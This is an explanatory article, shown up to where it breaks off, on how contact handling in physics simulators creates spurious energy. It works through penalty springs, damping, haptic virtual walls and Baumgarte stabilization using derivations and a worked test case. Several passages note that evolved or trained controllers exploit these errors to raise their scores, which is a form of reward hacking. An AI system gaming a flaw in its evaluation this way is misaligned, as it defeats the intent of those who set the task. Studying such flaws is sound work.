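# How contact handling in physics simulators creates energy, and how optimizers exploit it

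## What a simulator does when two bodies overlap

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move under gravity, motors, friction and collisions. Game studios use simulators for animation, and robotics researchers use them to train and test controllers. Many simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, which never change shape, and advance them through time in small steps. The length of each step, written h, is typically between a thousandth and a sixtieth of a second. Unlike real solids, a simulated body can end a step partly inside another one. The simulator then has to push the two apart, and the push can leave them with energy that nothing in the simulated world supplied. Researchers have reported evolved creatures and trained controllers that moved with the help of such errors.

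Take a 1 kg ball that falls about 1.3 m and reaches the floor at 5 m/s. With a time step of 0.01 s it covers 5 cm per step. Suppose its underside is 1 cm above the floor at the end of one step. At the end of the next it is 4 cm below, and the simulator computed nothing in between. Had the gap been 4 cm, the ball would have sunk in by only 1 cm. In general

d = s · v · h

where d is the overlap depth, v is the speed towards the floor, and s, the entry fraction, is the share of the step's travel that lies beyond the surface. Depth runs along the contact normal, the direction perpendicular to the touching surfaces. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the depth at first detection can reach v · h and no more. For the same ball that limit is 5 mm at h = 0.001 s and 8.3 cm at h = 1/60 s.

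A simulator could avoid most of this by backing up to find the moment of impact. Baraff (1997), in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*, explains the method with a particle dropped on a floor. The simulator returns to the last state without overlap, advances by half a step, checks again, and keeps halving the interval until the particle is within a small tolerance of the surface. Ten halvings of a 0.01 s step locate the impact to within about 10 microseconds, during which the ball moves 0.05 mm. But every impact anywhere in the scene interrupts the whole simulation. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, report that most modern robotics simulators use fixed time steps instead, because predicting collisions becomes intractable in complex scenes. They add that such simulators can avoid penetration errors only by reprojecting the bodies onto legal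 positions, which takes too much computation for robotics because it requires repeated collision detection. So simulators usually let bodies overlap and repair the overlap afterwards.

### The update loop

*ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a contact simulator for graphics processors, describes the pipeline that mainstream robotics simulators share: collision detection, contact resolution and time integration. Integration has two parts, so one pass through the loop looks like this:

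1. Detect contacts. The program discards distant pairs of bodies with a crude test on simple enclosing shapes, then examines the real geometry of the rest and records a contact point, a normal and a depth for each contact.
2. Compute the contact forces, or the impulses. An impulse is a change of momentum that the simulator applies at once within a time step.
3. Update the velocities.
4. Update the positions.

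The order of the last two operations defines the semi-implicit Euler method. With acceleration a and position x, it reads

v_new = v + h · a
x_new = x + h · v_new

Explicit Euler differs only in the second line, where it uses the old velocity. Jakab compares the two methods in *Real-Time Rigid Body Simulation with Constraints*, a student paper without peer review, and notes that energy tends to grow under explicit Euler, sometimes until the simulation "blows up", while the semi-implicit method approximately conserves it. Each step of the ball's free fall changes its energy by half of m · g² · h², about 0.005 J, which is a gain under explicit Euler and a loss under semi-implicit Euler. Over the 51 steps of the fall this comes to 0.25 J, or 2% of the 12.5 J that the ball should have when it reaches the floor. Bender, Erleben and Trinkle, in *Interactive Simulation of Rigid Body Dynamics in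 Computer Graphics*, point out that updating velocities first also lets the simulator change them to resolve a collision before it moves the bodies.

When the program checks for contacts, the ball is still 1 cm above the floor, so the program computes no contact force and moves the ball 4 cm into the floor. On the next pass, it has to stop the ball and also remove the overlap. An upward impulse of 5 kg·m/s brings the ball's velocity to zero but leaves it 4 cm deep.

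Simulators remove the remaining overlap by applying a spring force, changing the bodies' velocities, or moving the bodies directly. A penalty spring pushes the bodies apart with a force that grows with depth. It is a type of compliant contact model. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains that these models approximate how real objects deform and resist, but need small time steps because the forces change so steeply. In Baumgarte stabilization, the solver computes an impulse that makes the bodies separate at a speed proportional to the depth. In sample code from the developer of the game-physics engine Box2D (2024), that speed is 0.2 times the depth divided by the time step. The developer says the method takes little computation but is crude, and warns that it can create energy and jitter without careful tuning. Position correction moves the bodies without changing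 their real velocities. Box2D does this with "pseudo-velocities" that never enter the bodies' kinetic energy.

Using a spring to correct an overlap is similar to demanding a velocity that separates the bodies. The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), an open-source simulator, has two correction settings that can reproduce any spring and damper, according to its user guide.

### The energy account

Whether a correction has added energy is a question of bookkeeping. The kinetic energy of a body with mass m and speed v is ½mv², with a further term for rotation. Potential energy depends on position. For a body at height y under gravity g it is mgy, and a spring that belongs to the model, such as a tendon, stores some too. The sum of kinetic and potential energy is the mechanical energy. Actuator work is what the motors put in: force times the distance moved along it, or torque times the angle turned,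 with a negative sign when a motor brakes. An energy account compares these quantities step by step:

change in mechanical energy ≤ work done by actuators and other modelled sources

Wind or a moving platform would count as another modelled source. Gravity does not appear on the right-hand side because the potential energy already accounts for it. The relation is an inequality because friction, damping and impacts remove energy. Any energy above the bound is spurious, apart from a small allowance for integration errors like the 0.005 J per step above.

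A fixed floor cannot be a source. Jakab derives this for ideal constraints: the constraint force acts only along directions in which the constraint permits no motion, so force times velocity is zero. Baumgarte stabilization demands a velocity along exactly those directions, and the constraint force then does work. For a single body on a fixed floor the amount is simple to compute. If a contact impulse p changes the body's velocity along the normal from v₁ to v₂, with upward velocities positive, then

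change in kinetic energy = p · (v₁ + v₂) / 2

A contact can push but not pull, so p is never negative. In an ordinary collision, v₁ points down and v₂ is no larger than the speed of arrival, so v₁ + v₂ is zero or negative. But a body at rest inside the floor has v₁ = 0, so any upward velocity from the correction adds kinetic energy.

Spurious bounce is a different fault. The coefficient of restitution sets how much a collision should bounce: it is the speed of separation divided by the speed of approach, with 0 for no bounce and 1 for no loss. If the coefficient is 0, the ball that arrives at 5 m/s should stop dead and lose all its 12.5 J. Suppose the overlap correction sends it up again at 1 m/s. The contact has returned 0.5 J that it should have absorbed, which is wrong, and familiar enough that the ODE list of frequently asked questions has an entry for users whose bodies bounce or penetrate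 with restitution at zero. But the ball still leaves with far less than it brought, so the energy account shows no breach. (Where a contact lasts several steps, the comparison has to run from before the contact to after it, or else include the energy stored in the contact spring.)

Spurious bounce can let a walking robot use less energy per footfall than it should, but it can only return energy that motors or gravity supplied earlier. Spurious energy has no such limit, and a body that repeats the contact can gain more each time. Checking the energy balance is not enough to detect spurious bounce, which requires the stricter test of comparing the speed after contact with the speed the restitution setting allows.

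An unexplained energy gain can have causes other than overlap. Bender and colleagues point out that a common way of combining impact rules for the normal and sideways directions can generate energy in oblique collisions, and that Stronge developed an impact law to prevent this. Le Lidec and colleagues describe how a widely used simplification of the friction problem lets the normal force do positive work on a sliding contact. In their experiment, a cube that should have slid along a plane began to bounce.

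### Where overlap comes from

Fast motion is the most obvious cause of overlap, and limbs move faster than they look. The tip of a 1 m limb turning at 10 radians per second moves at 10 m/s, so it travels 10 cm in a time step of 0.01 s.

A motor can also hold a limb inside a surface. According to the ODE guide, a soft contact gives way in proportion to the force on it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, gives the same rule for solvers that soften contacts on purpose, with the steady overlap equal to the load times the compliance. If a contact yields 0.1 mm per newton, a motor that presses a foot down with 200 N keeps it 2 cm deep for as long as it presses. If the contact behaves as a linear spring, pressing the foot in slowly takes 2 J of work, so the contact can legitimately return 2 J on release, and any energy beyond that is spurious.

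Bodies can also sink into each other when the solver stops too early. In a stack of boxes or a robot on four feet, the impulse at one contact changes the impulses required at the others. Many engines solve the contacts one at a time and repeat the round until the impulses settle or the engine reaches its iteration limit. Games typically allow 4 to 8 rounds, according to Box2D. Any remaining approach speed carries the bodies into each other. At a time step of h = 0.01 s, a remaining speed of 0.1 m/s adds 1 mm of overlap per step, or 5 cm after 50 steps if nothing corrects it. Large differences in mass make the problem worse. When Le Lidec and colleagues put a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the solvers that worked contact by contact reached their iteration limit before converging and produced unrealistic motion. Solvers that treated all the contacts together handled the same stack.

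Some overlaps exist before the first step. A program that generates bodies or poses at random may place a foot under the floor or two body parts in the same spot. Bender and colleagues mention such infeasible starting conditions along with prescribed motion, where a joint has to follow a fixed trajectory even if something is in the way. In both cases the contact problem may have no solution without overlap, and then a better solver would not help.

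It is hard to say how deep overlaps get in everyday use. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared the papers that introduced each engine and found that only two report a penetration depth and none states a default time step. It also cautions that the published depths cannot be compared with one another.

An optimizer is any search process, such as evolution or reinforcement learning, that selects behaviour by its score, even if the score came from a motion that happens to trigger a contact error. Le Lidec and colleagues estimate that training can take billions of calls to the simulator, so an error that occurs once in a million steps turns up thousands of times. Each time the error raises the score, the behaviour that triggered it becomes more common in the next round.

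### A test case

We can compare the three corrections with one example, a 1 kg body at rest with its lowest point 5 cm inside a fixed floor. The body has no motor, the time step is 0.01 s, and gravity is off while the body leaves the floor. A body moving at 5 m/s could sink at most 5 cm before the simulator detects the overlap, so this depth is severe but plausible.

Because the body starts at rest, it has no kinetic energy for the contact to return as a bounce, so all the kinetic energy it has on leaving the floor is spurious. For comparison, lifting 1 kg by 5 cm against ordinary gravity, which this example omits, takes 0.49 J. A 1 kg body that covers 5 cm in a single step moves at 5 m/s and has 12.5 J of kinetic energy.

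A spring compressed by 5 cm stores the energy used to compress it, so releasing it creates no new energy. In the test case, the body appears at that depth without any work being done, which adds the spring's energy to the system.

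## Penalty springs: energy gained on entry and exit

The force of a linear penalty spring is k · x, where x is the penetration depth and k is the spring's stiffness in newtons per metre. Unlike a real spring, a simulated one can return more energy than it took to compress, because the program computes the force from the position at one instant and applies it for the whole step.

Gillespie and Cutkosky, in *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, describe two timing errors that follow from this. They studied haptic devices, which are motorized handles that let a person feel a simulated object, but similar errors arise when the moving body is also simulated. The body crosses the surface between two steps, so when the program first detects contact, the spring is already compressed and holds energy that the body did no work to supply. The body also leaves the surface partway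 through a step, and the last force keeps pushing it until that step ends.

For example, a 1 kg body moving at 1 m/s hits a spring of stiffness k = 30,000 N/m, with a time step of h = 0.01 s and no gravity. The body approaches at 1 cm per step. If it is exactly at the surface at the end of one step, it is 1 cm deep at the end of the next. The spring then holds 1.5 J, three times the body's kinetic energy of 0.5 J. Its force of 300 N acts for 0.01 s and changes the velocity by 3 m/s, from 1 m/s inwards to 2 m/s outwards, so the body leaves with 2 J.

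If the same body starts half a centimetre higher, it is 5 mm deep at first detection, the force is 150 N, and the velocity changes by only 1.5 m/s. The body leaves at 0.5 m/s with 0.125 J of kinetic energy. A real spring would have pushed harder as the body sank further, but the simulated force stays at its first value for the whole step. An out-of-date force can therefore be too weak as well as too strong, depending on when during the step the body crosses the surface.

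### The gain from one contact

The calculation below is original, with no published source behind it, but a reader can check every line by hand. Measure the depth x and the velocity v inwards from the surface. While the body is inside, semi-implicit Euler gives

v_new = v − h · (k/m) · x
x_new = x + h · v_new

These two lines leave one quantity unchanged:

C = v² + (k/m) · x² − h · (k/m) · x · v

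Evaluating C for the new state confirms this. Substituting x + h · v_new for x_new gives v_new² + (k/m) · x² + h · (k/m) · x · v_new. Substituting v − h · (k/m) · x for v_new then gives C for the old state.

The first two terms of C are the mechanical energy, multiplied by 2/m. The third is the reason why the simulator does not conserve that energy exactly. How coarse the time step is for the spring depends on a single number, the stiffness number:

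r = h² · k / m

When the program first detects contact, the depth is s · h · v_in, where s is the entry fraction. Putting this into C gives v_in² · (1 − r · s · (1 − s)). The last step inside the floor carries the body out to a distance t · h · v_out beyond the surface, where t is the share of that step's travel that lies outside, and C is then v_out² · (1 − r · t · (1 − t)). Since C has not changed,

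energy out / energy in = (1 − r · s · (1 − s)) / (1 − r · t · (1 − t))

The ratio of exit speed to arrival speed does not depend on the arrival speed. With the worst timing and r = 3, a 1 kg body that arrives at 5 m/s leaves at 10 m/s, and its kinetic energy rises from 12.5 J to 50 J.

The product s · (1 − s) is 0 when s is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1/4 when s is 1/2, so the formula limits the gain to at most 1/(1 − r/4). This bound grows without limit as r approaches 4. Bouncing bodies reach it only at certain values of r, such as 3, because s and r together determine t. Working through the update by hand for r between 2 and 4 shows that the largest gain an arriving body can get is (r − 1)², which equals the bound at r = 3 and approaches 9 as r approaches 4.

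The undamped spring's stability limit is r = 4. C can be written as the square of the average of v and v_new, plus (1 − r/4) · (k/m) · x². Below r = 4, both terms are positive, so a constant C keeps depth and speed bounded. Above r = 4, the second term is negative, and a body that stays in contact, for instance because a motor presses it down, can oscillate with growing amplitude.

The table shows a single contact for a 1 kg body, simulated with h = 0.01 s. The mean is calculated as if every entry fraction were equally likely.

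| r | k (N/m) | Lowest energy ratio | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.89 | 1.005 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 15,000 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 25,000 | 0.44 | 1.23 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 35,000 | 0.16 | 2.47 | 6.25 |

The body gains no energy at r = 1 or r = 2. At these values, half an oscillation of the simulated spring takes a whole number of steps, three at r = 1 and two at r = 2, so the body's exit mirrors its entry, with t = s. This coincidence gives no protection in practice, because a slightly lighter body or a second contact point changes r.

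### Chance contacts and chosen ones

No mean in the table is below 1, and the same holds for every r below the stability limit, because the update preserves area. We can plot each state of the body as a point, with depth on one axis and velocity on the other. The velocity update slides points parallel to the velocity axis by an amount that depends only on depth, and the position update slides them parallel to the depth axis by an amount that depends only on velocity. These slides change the shape of a patch of points but not its area.

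Consider bodies whose arrival speeds lie in a narrow band dv_in and whose entry fractions lie in a narrow band ds. They fill an area of h · v_in · dv_in · ds. On leaving they fill h · v_out · dv_out · dt, which must be the same. The spring is linear, so doubling the arrival speed doubles the exit speed and the ratio dv_out/dv_in equals v_out/v_in. It follows that

energy out / energy in = ds / dt

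Contacts that multiply the energy by 4 therefore occupy a range of exit fractions a quarter as wide as their range of entry fractions. The update is reversible, so each exit fraction between 0 and 1 comes from exactly one entry fraction, and the widths of the exit ranges add up to 1. This makes the average of energy in divided by energy out exactly 1. Positive numbers whose reciprocals average 1 must themselves average at least 1, so the mean of energy out divided by energy in is at least 1. For example, if one of two equally likely contacts doubles the energy, the other must reduce it to two thirds, and the mean is 1.33.

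The typical body also gains energy, so the mean gain doesn't come only from a few extreme cases. At r = 3, two contacts in three add energy. If successive entry fractions are independent, a long run of bounces multiplies the energy by about 1.36 per contact. They may not be independent, because a body that bounces regularly may keep returning to the same few fractions, so that its gains and losses cancel.

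*Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* (2010) describes an experiment in which the timing of penalty forces affected the energy. A vertical spring with a mass at each end bounced on a fixed plane, and penalty forces handled the contact. When these forces acted at fixed multiples of their own time step, the energy wobbled slightly but did not drift. When each force instead started its clock at the moment of contact, the energy appeared to rise steadily. Starting the clock at contact always makes s zero, which sets the numerator of the fraction above to 1. The denominator is never more than 1, so each contact can only add energy or leave it unchanged. This is a likely explanation of the result but not a proof, because the simulated system was more complicated than a single body on a single spring.

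An optimizer that can influence the moment of contact has the same advantage. At r = 3, a body that always meets the floor with the best timing goes from 0.5 J to 512 J in five contacts, while one with random timing typically ends up with a little over 2 J. Approximate timing is enough to gain energy. If a body moves at 1 m/s and covers 1 cm per step, its energy at least doubles in any crossing where it ends a step within about 2 mm of the surface. Once the optimizer finds such a motion, a deterministic simulator will reproduce it every time.

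### The test case

In the test case from the previous section, a 1 kg body starts at rest 5 cm inside the floor. With k = 30,000 N/m the spring holds

½ · 30,000 · 0.05² = 37.5 J

A real spring would push with 1,500 N at first and less and less as the body rose, and after about 9 ms the body would leave at 8.7 m/s with those 37.5 J. The simulator applies the full 1,500 N for 10 ms. The body reaches 15 m/s within a single step and ends that step 10 cm above the floor, with

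½ · 1 · 15² = 112.5 J

The body's 112.5 J is enough to lift it 11.5 m under ordinary gravity, and all of it is spurious. If a motor had pressed the body down slowly, the motor would have supplied 37.5 J, but the other 75 J would still come from holding the force too long.

A smaller time step removes only part of the error. At h = 0.001 s the stiffness number falls to 0.03 and the body leaves with between 37.5 and 37.8 J, so the timing error is almost gone. But the energy that came with the starting position remains, whatever the time step. A softer spring would reduce it, since the stored energy is proportional to k, but bodies would then overlap more deeply in normal use.

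### Choosing the spring and the time step

To keep the gain from any bounce below 1%, r has to stay below about 0.04. With a 1 kg body and h = 0.01 s, this limits the stiffness to about 400 N/m. The body then sinks 2.5 cm into the floor at rest and about 25 cm when it lands at 5 m/s. Reducing h to 0.001 s raises the stiffness limit to 40,000 N/m and shrinks the two depths to 0.25 mm and 2.5 cm, but requires ten times as many steps.

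The mass in r is the mass the contact has to move, which can be much less than the whole body's mass. A uniform 1 kg limb swinging about a fixed hinge resists a push at its tip like a 1/3 kg mass. With k = 10,000 N/m and h = 0.01 s, r is 1 for a free 1 kg block and 3 for the tip of the limb. Several contacts on one body also add up. When a block lands flat on four springs that would each have r = 0.9 alone, they act like one spring with r = 3.6.

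Engineers who simulate sand and powders have studied this problem for decades. They use the discrete element method, which represents each grain as a separate particle and usually handles contacts with springs. O'Sullivan and Bray (2004), in *Selecting a suitable time step for discrete element simulations*, showed that published recommendations often set the limit on the time step too high. Otsubo, O'Sullivan and Shire (2017), in *Empirical assessment of the critical time increment*, found that the largest stable time step depends on the particle mass, the highest contact stiffness and the most contacts on any one particle. According to Burns and Hanley (2016), in *Establishing stable time-steps for DEM simulations of non-collinear planar collisions*, the usual estimates rest on so many assumptions that they need large safety factors. The soft-body simulator in Hiller and Lipson's *Dynamic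 Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (2014) has such a margin. Its time-step rule keeps r below about 0.025 for the stiffest bond in the body, and its floor is only as stiff as the material that touches it.

Stability does not guarantee accuracy. The undamped update is stable at r = 3, yet one bounce can quadruple the energy. In *Analytical study of the accuracy of discrete element simulations*, Hanley and O'Sullivan (2017) compared energy balances at the start and end of a single time step. They found that the errors grow faster than linearly with both the time step and the collision speed, whatever the contact model, and that a smaller step usually reduces them. The single-spring formula fits this pattern, because the cap on the relative gain grows roughly with h² while r is small, and the collision energy grows with v². Hanley and O'Sullivan analysed velocity-Verlet, a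 different but closely related integration method, and confirmed their main results with a commercial program.

*A Variational Integrator for the Discrete Element Method* (2021) compared integrators on a single collision between two particles, joined by a linear spring and damper during contact. The time steps were about 1/160, 1/16 and 1/3.2 of the contact's duration, which for an undamped spring correspond to r of about 0.0004, 0.04 and 1. At the finest step, the paper's new integrator agreed with LAMMPS, an established particle simulator. At the middle step, the second-order version of the new integrator still compared well. At the coarsest step, every integrator tested got the amount of dissipated energy wrong.

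The arrival speed drops out of r only because the spring is linear. Many particle simulators use Hertzian contact, in which stiffness increases with depth, as it does between real elastic spheres. A faster impact reaches a stiffer part of the spring, so a time step that is safe for a walking robot may be too coarse once the robot learns to stamp. Burns, Piiroinen and Hanley (2019) analysed how the critical time step changes with collision speed and damping.

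Simulators can also address the timing errors directly. In *Continuous penalty forces*, Tang, Manocha and colleagues attribute the poor stability of penalty methods to sudden jumps in the force. Their algorithm traces the colliding surfaces along their paths and adds up the force over the time they overlap, instead of using one value for the whole step.

### Damping

Most penalty contacts include a damper, which resists motion along the contact normal with a force c · v, where c is the damping coefficient. This works well with a moderate time step. For example, if the same 1 kg body arrives at 1 m/s with s = 1 and the spring has r = 0.5, it leaves with 0.56 J without damping, a gain of 13%. A damper with c = 20 N·s/m reduces the exit energy to 0.30 J, provided the contact never pulls on the body.

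With a coarse time step, a damper can add energy instead of removing it. An explicit damper computes its force from the velocity at the start of the step. At r = 3 and s = 1, the body enters and leaves within one step, so the damper uses only the inward velocity, and its force adds to the outward push. With c = 30 N·s/m, the body leaves at 2.3 m/s instead of 2 m/s, and its energy rises from 2 J to 2.6 J.

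A damper can even add energy without a spring. Its update is

v_new = (1 − h · c / m) · v

If h · c / m is below 1, the body slows down. Between 1 and 2, it reverses direction and slows down, so the bounce is spurious but adds no energy. Above 2, it reverses and speeds up. With m = 1 kg and h = 0.01 s, the body gains energy when c exceeds 200 N·s/m. At 250 N·s/m, the velocity is multiplied by −1.5, so a body that has barely touched the floor at 1 m/s leaves at 1.5 m/s, and its energy rises from 0.5 J to 1.1 J. If a heavy load keeps the body in contact, the reversals repeat and grow until it breaks free.

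Spring and damper also share one stability budget. For the combined update, the condition is

r + 2 · h · c / m < 4

Critical damping, the least damping that stops a body from oscillating on its spring, is c = 2√(km). Substituting this into the condition gives r < 0.69. With k = 30,000 N/m and h = 0.01 s, critical damping is 346 N·s/m, far above the 50 N·s/m that the condition allows.

Damping can also hide an error without removing it. The *Review of contact models used in Discrete Element Method (DEM)* (2025) found that a widely used way of computing the sideways force in a contact left the kinetic energy associated with slipping about 3% higher after the collision than before. The force model caused this gain, not the time step. The review suggests that the anomaly went largely unnoticed because most simulations use inelastic particles, which lose more energy in the collision than the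 model adds. A trained controller could similarly exploit a spurious gain even though its total energy falls at every footstep.

### Virtual walls

Haptics researchers have worked out exactly how much damping is enough, at least for one simple contact. A person holds the handle of a haptic device and pushes it against a virtual wall, a penalty spring that the device's motor produces. The computer reads the handle's position once per sampling period T and holds the motor force constant until the next reading.

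As the handle moves in, the force lags behind the position and is too low, so the person does too little work. On the way out the force is too high, so the wall returns too much energy. Gillespie and Cutkosky note that simply pushing on the wall and letting go is an effective way to extract energy from it. The person feels the surplus as chatter, a vibration typically between 10 and 50 Hz. Some users can cause it deliberately by pressing in a certain way, and a wall that chatters for one person may be stable for another.

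Engineers call a device passive if nobody can ever take more energy out of it than went in. Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*, established the condition for a sampled wall:

b > K · T / 2 + |B|

K is the stiffness of the wall and T is the sampling period. The device's physical damping, b, is friction proportional to speed, and B is the damping that the computer adds. Both are in newton-seconds per metre. With K = 5,000 N/m and B = 0, the wall needs 25 N·s/m of physical damping at T = 0.01 s and 2.5 N·s/m at T = 0.001 s.

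The first term comes from comparing the energy added and removed during one sampling period. If the handle moves a distance Δ in that time, the outdated force adds K · Δ² / 2 of energy, whether the handle is moving in or out. The physical damping removes at least b · Δ² / T, which is more than the force adds if b is greater than K · T / 2.

The second term means that virtual damping makes the requirement stricter, because the computer estimates velocity from the last two positions and the estimate is therefore late. If the handle vibrates so fast that it reverses at every reading, the virtual damper pushes with the motion instead of against it.

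Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound for a Class of Sampled-Data Systems*, found a gap in the original derivation and supplied a rigorous proof of the same bound. They also calculated that, without virtual damping, the required physical damping triples if the computer responds one sampling period late, to 75 N·s/m for the wall with T = 0.01 s. Without delay, another formula for estimating velocity appears to remove the need for physical damping if B is large enough, but they showed that a delay of any fraction of a sampling period eliminates this advantage.

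Researchers have disagreed about whether the condition also covers the late start of the wall. A chapter of Gillespie's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Contact Instability in the Virtual Wall*, objects that Colgate's argument leaves out the energy in a spring that is already compressed when the computer switches it on. Roberts and colleagues maintain that the condition guarantees passivity for a one-sided wall as well. The leak calculation supports them for a pure spring. The depth at first detection cannot exceed the distance Δ that the handle covered in that period, so the spring starts with at most K · Δ² / 2 of energy that the handle did no work to store. The physical damping has already removed at least that much on the way in.

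The condition does not carry over directly to a simulated body, because a handle moves continuously while the force stays constant. For an undamped mass, this makes the counterpart of C grow by a factor of 1 + r/2 in every sampling period. Under semi-implicit Euler, the body also moves in steps, C stays constant, and only entry and exit change the energy. Gillespie and Cutkosky simulated a mass of 0.356 kg against the wall with K = 5,000 N/m and T = 0.01 s, which gives r = 1.4. With no damping anywhere, the mass bounced higher and higher.

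They then removed the two faults one at a time. When the controller predicted the position half a period ahead, most of the growth disappeared, but the bounces stayed irregular, some too high and some too low. The motion became indistinguishable from that of a continuous wall only after they also corrected for the exact moments of entry and exit. In an informal test on a real device, prediction alone stopped sustained oscillations at settings where the ordinary wall produced them, though the paper gives no measurements.

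## Baumgarte stabilization: overlap turned into speed

Baumgarte stabilization was originally a way to correct joints that drift apart. A joint is a constraint, an equation that the bodies' positions must satisfy. Hodges (2020), in *Game Physics*, uses the example of a bead on a circular wire, whose distance from the centre must equal the radius. The error in this equation is φ, its rate of change is φ' and its acceleration is φ''. A solver that works with forces cannot set φ directly, so it chooses the force from the wire that makes φ'' zero. If φ and φ' are zero at the start, they should stay zero.

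Every step adds a small numerical error, and the equation φ'' = 0 does not remove it. A bead drifting off the wire at 1 mm/s keeps drifting at that speed. Baumgarte and Ostermeyer (1986), in *Quasi-Generalized Variables*, report that position errors grow roughly with the square of time, almost regardless of how good the integration program is.

Baumgarte (1972), in *Stabilization of constraints and integrals of motion in dynamical systems*, proposed that the solver enforce a different equation:

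φ'' + a · φ' + b · φ = 0

Here a and b are positive constants. The error obeys the same equation as a mass on a damped spring, so it dies away. With a = 20 per second and b = 100 per second squared, a bead that starts at rest 1 cm off the wire is about 0.4 mm from it half a second later. In an exact solution the two extra terms would be zero. Baumgarte and Ostermeyer compare them to a regulator in control engineering, which responds to an error and to its rate of change. They also concede that nobody had shown in general whether stabilization improves the solution as a whole or only reduces the constraint errors.

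Choosing the constants is hard. Weinstein, Teran and Fedkiw mention this difficulty in *Dynamic Simulation of Articulated Rigid Bodies with Contact and Collision* as one reason to look for another method. *Stabilization of constrained mechanical systems with DAEs and invariant manifolds* argues that the search for better values will remain frustrating.

### The required separation speed

Game engines and many robotics simulators solve for velocities, so they use a shorter version of the equation, φ' = −α · φ. de Jong (2014), in *Rigid-Body Simulation Using Gaming Engines*, shows how engines choose α. They set it to β/h, where β is the correction fraction, the share of the error that the solver tries to remove in one step. For a contact with overlap depth d, the rule becomes

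separation speed ≥ β · d / h

In the test case, with the 1 kg body 5 cm inside the floor, a solver with β = 0.2 requires a separation speed of 0.2 · 0.05 / 0.01 = 1 m/s and applies an impulse of 1 kg·m/s. The body now has 0.5 J of kinetic energy, all of it spurious.

During that step the body rises 1 cm. With 4 cm of overlap left, the required speed is 0.8 m/s, but the body is already moving at 1 m/s. Slowing it down would take a downward pull, which a contact cannot exert, so the rule for contacts is an inequality and the solver applies no impulse. After five steps the body reaches the surface, still moving at 1 m/s.

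In a contact, Baumgarte's method can only add speed, but in a joint it removes the correcting speed along with the error, because a joint's force can act in both directions. If the same 5 cm error were in a joint, the solver would slow the body to 0.8 m/s in the second step, 0.64 m/s in the third, and so on. After 20 steps the error would be 0.6 mm and the speed about 1 cm/s.

Gravity can do the braking that the contact cannot. In de Jong's worked example, a 1 kg sphere ends a step 1 m inside the floor, with β = 0.2 and an unusually long time step of 1 s. The solver sends it upwards at 0.2 m/s, and over the following steps the overlap shrinks gradually towards zero without any pop-out. The required speed falls by β² · d / h from the first step to the next, while gravity takes away g · h. Gravity is strong enough to keep the body at the required speed if

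d ≤ g · h² / β²

With β = 0.2, this depth is 245 m in de Jong's example, 2.5 cm at h = 0.01 s and 0.25 mm at h = 0.001 s. A body deeper than this moves faster than the solver requires, and if the overlap is more than roughly twice this depth, the body is still moving when it reaches the surface. With gravity on, the body in the test case crosses the surface at about 0.3 m/s, after using most of its energy to climb. *Stable, Robust, and Versatile Multibody Dynamics Animation* (Erleben, 2004) illustrates the effect with a resting box that bounces off its support after stabilization corrects an overlap.

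### Why a finer time step can make it worse

Reducing the time step increases the energy this correction adds, even though it usually makes a simulation more accurate. If the body in the test case starts at the same depth with h = 0.001 s, the required speed is 10 m/s and the energy is 50 J, because the solver still applies a velocity meant to remove a fifth of the overlap in one step, and the step is now a tenth as long. The energy, ½ · m · (β · d / h)², equals the energy stored at that depth by a spring of stiffness m · β² / h². For a 1 kg body, this stiffness is 400 N/m at h = 0.01 s and 40,000 N/m at h = 0.001 s.

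Overlap that comes from motion is another matter, because it shrinks with the time step. A body that arrives at speed v sinks in by s · v · h before the solver detects the contact, where s is the entry fraction. Putting this depth into the rule gives

pop-out speed = β · s · v

and the time step cancels. A 1 kg ball that arrives at 5 m/s with s = 0.8 is 4 cm deep at h = 0.01 s and 4 mm deep at h = 0.001 s. In both cases the solver sends it back at 0.8 m/s with 0.32 J, about 2.6% of the 12.5 J it brought. Gravity makes the coarser step look better. Climbing 4 cm takes 0.39 J, so that ball settles at the surface, while the other needs only 0.04 J for its 4 mm and leaves at about 0.75 m/s.

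A smaller time step is therefore dangerous mainly when the depth of the overlap does not depend on the step size, such as when the simulation starts in a bad pose or a motor holds a limb inside a surface.

Neither β nor s can exceed 1, so a ball that should not bounce at all never leaves faster than it arrived. The bounce is spurious, but it adds no net energy. With β = 0.2 the contact returns at most 4% of the ball's incoming kinetic energy, and with β = 0.8 at most 64%.

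### Measured energy in bouncing bodies

A passive body can gain energy if it is meant to bounce. With restitution alone, it would leave at e · v, where e is the restitution coefficient. In de Jong's formulation, the solver adds the Baumgarte speed, so the body leaves at (e + β · s) · v and gains energy whenever e + β · s is greater than 1. With e = 1 and β = 0.2, the energy grows by up to 44% per bounce. If all entry fractions are equally likely, the mean gain is 21%, and the energy roughly doubles in four bounces. A solver that used the larger of the two speeds instead of their sum would avoid this gain.

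De Jong's measurements agree with the formula. He dropped a perfectly elastic sphere on a fixed plane in the version of Bullet, a game-physics engine, built into the 3D program Blender 2.67. The sphere's energy should have stayed constant but appeared to increase. Reducing the time step from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001 s did not bring the motion closer to the correct one. He then programmed the corrections separately in Matlab. With Baumgarte stabilization and β = 0.2, reducing the time step again did not help, but a method that corrected positions instead of velocities converged on the right answer.

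De Jong describes the gain in Bullet as pseudo-random. The entry fraction may explain this, since it changes from one bounce to the next and a tiny difference in height can alter it. But the comparison is complicated because Bullet appeared to use Baumgarte stabilization for shallow overlaps and position correction for deep ones. De Jong also warns that later versions may behave differently.

He tested the method on a joint by simulating a pendulum, a point mass swinging on a rigid link, with h = 0.1 s and β = 0.2. Without stabilization, the link's length was badly wrong almost immediately. With stabilization, the error stopped growing, and the mass oscillated at the end of the link as if on a spring.

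### How a controlled body can gain energy

The required speed does not depend on mass, so the solver applies whatever impulse it takes to push a heavy body out of a given overlap as fast as a light one. A ball gains nothing from this because the same mass enters and leaves the overlap. But a body with joints can push a light limb into the floor and then make the solver lift everything attached to it.

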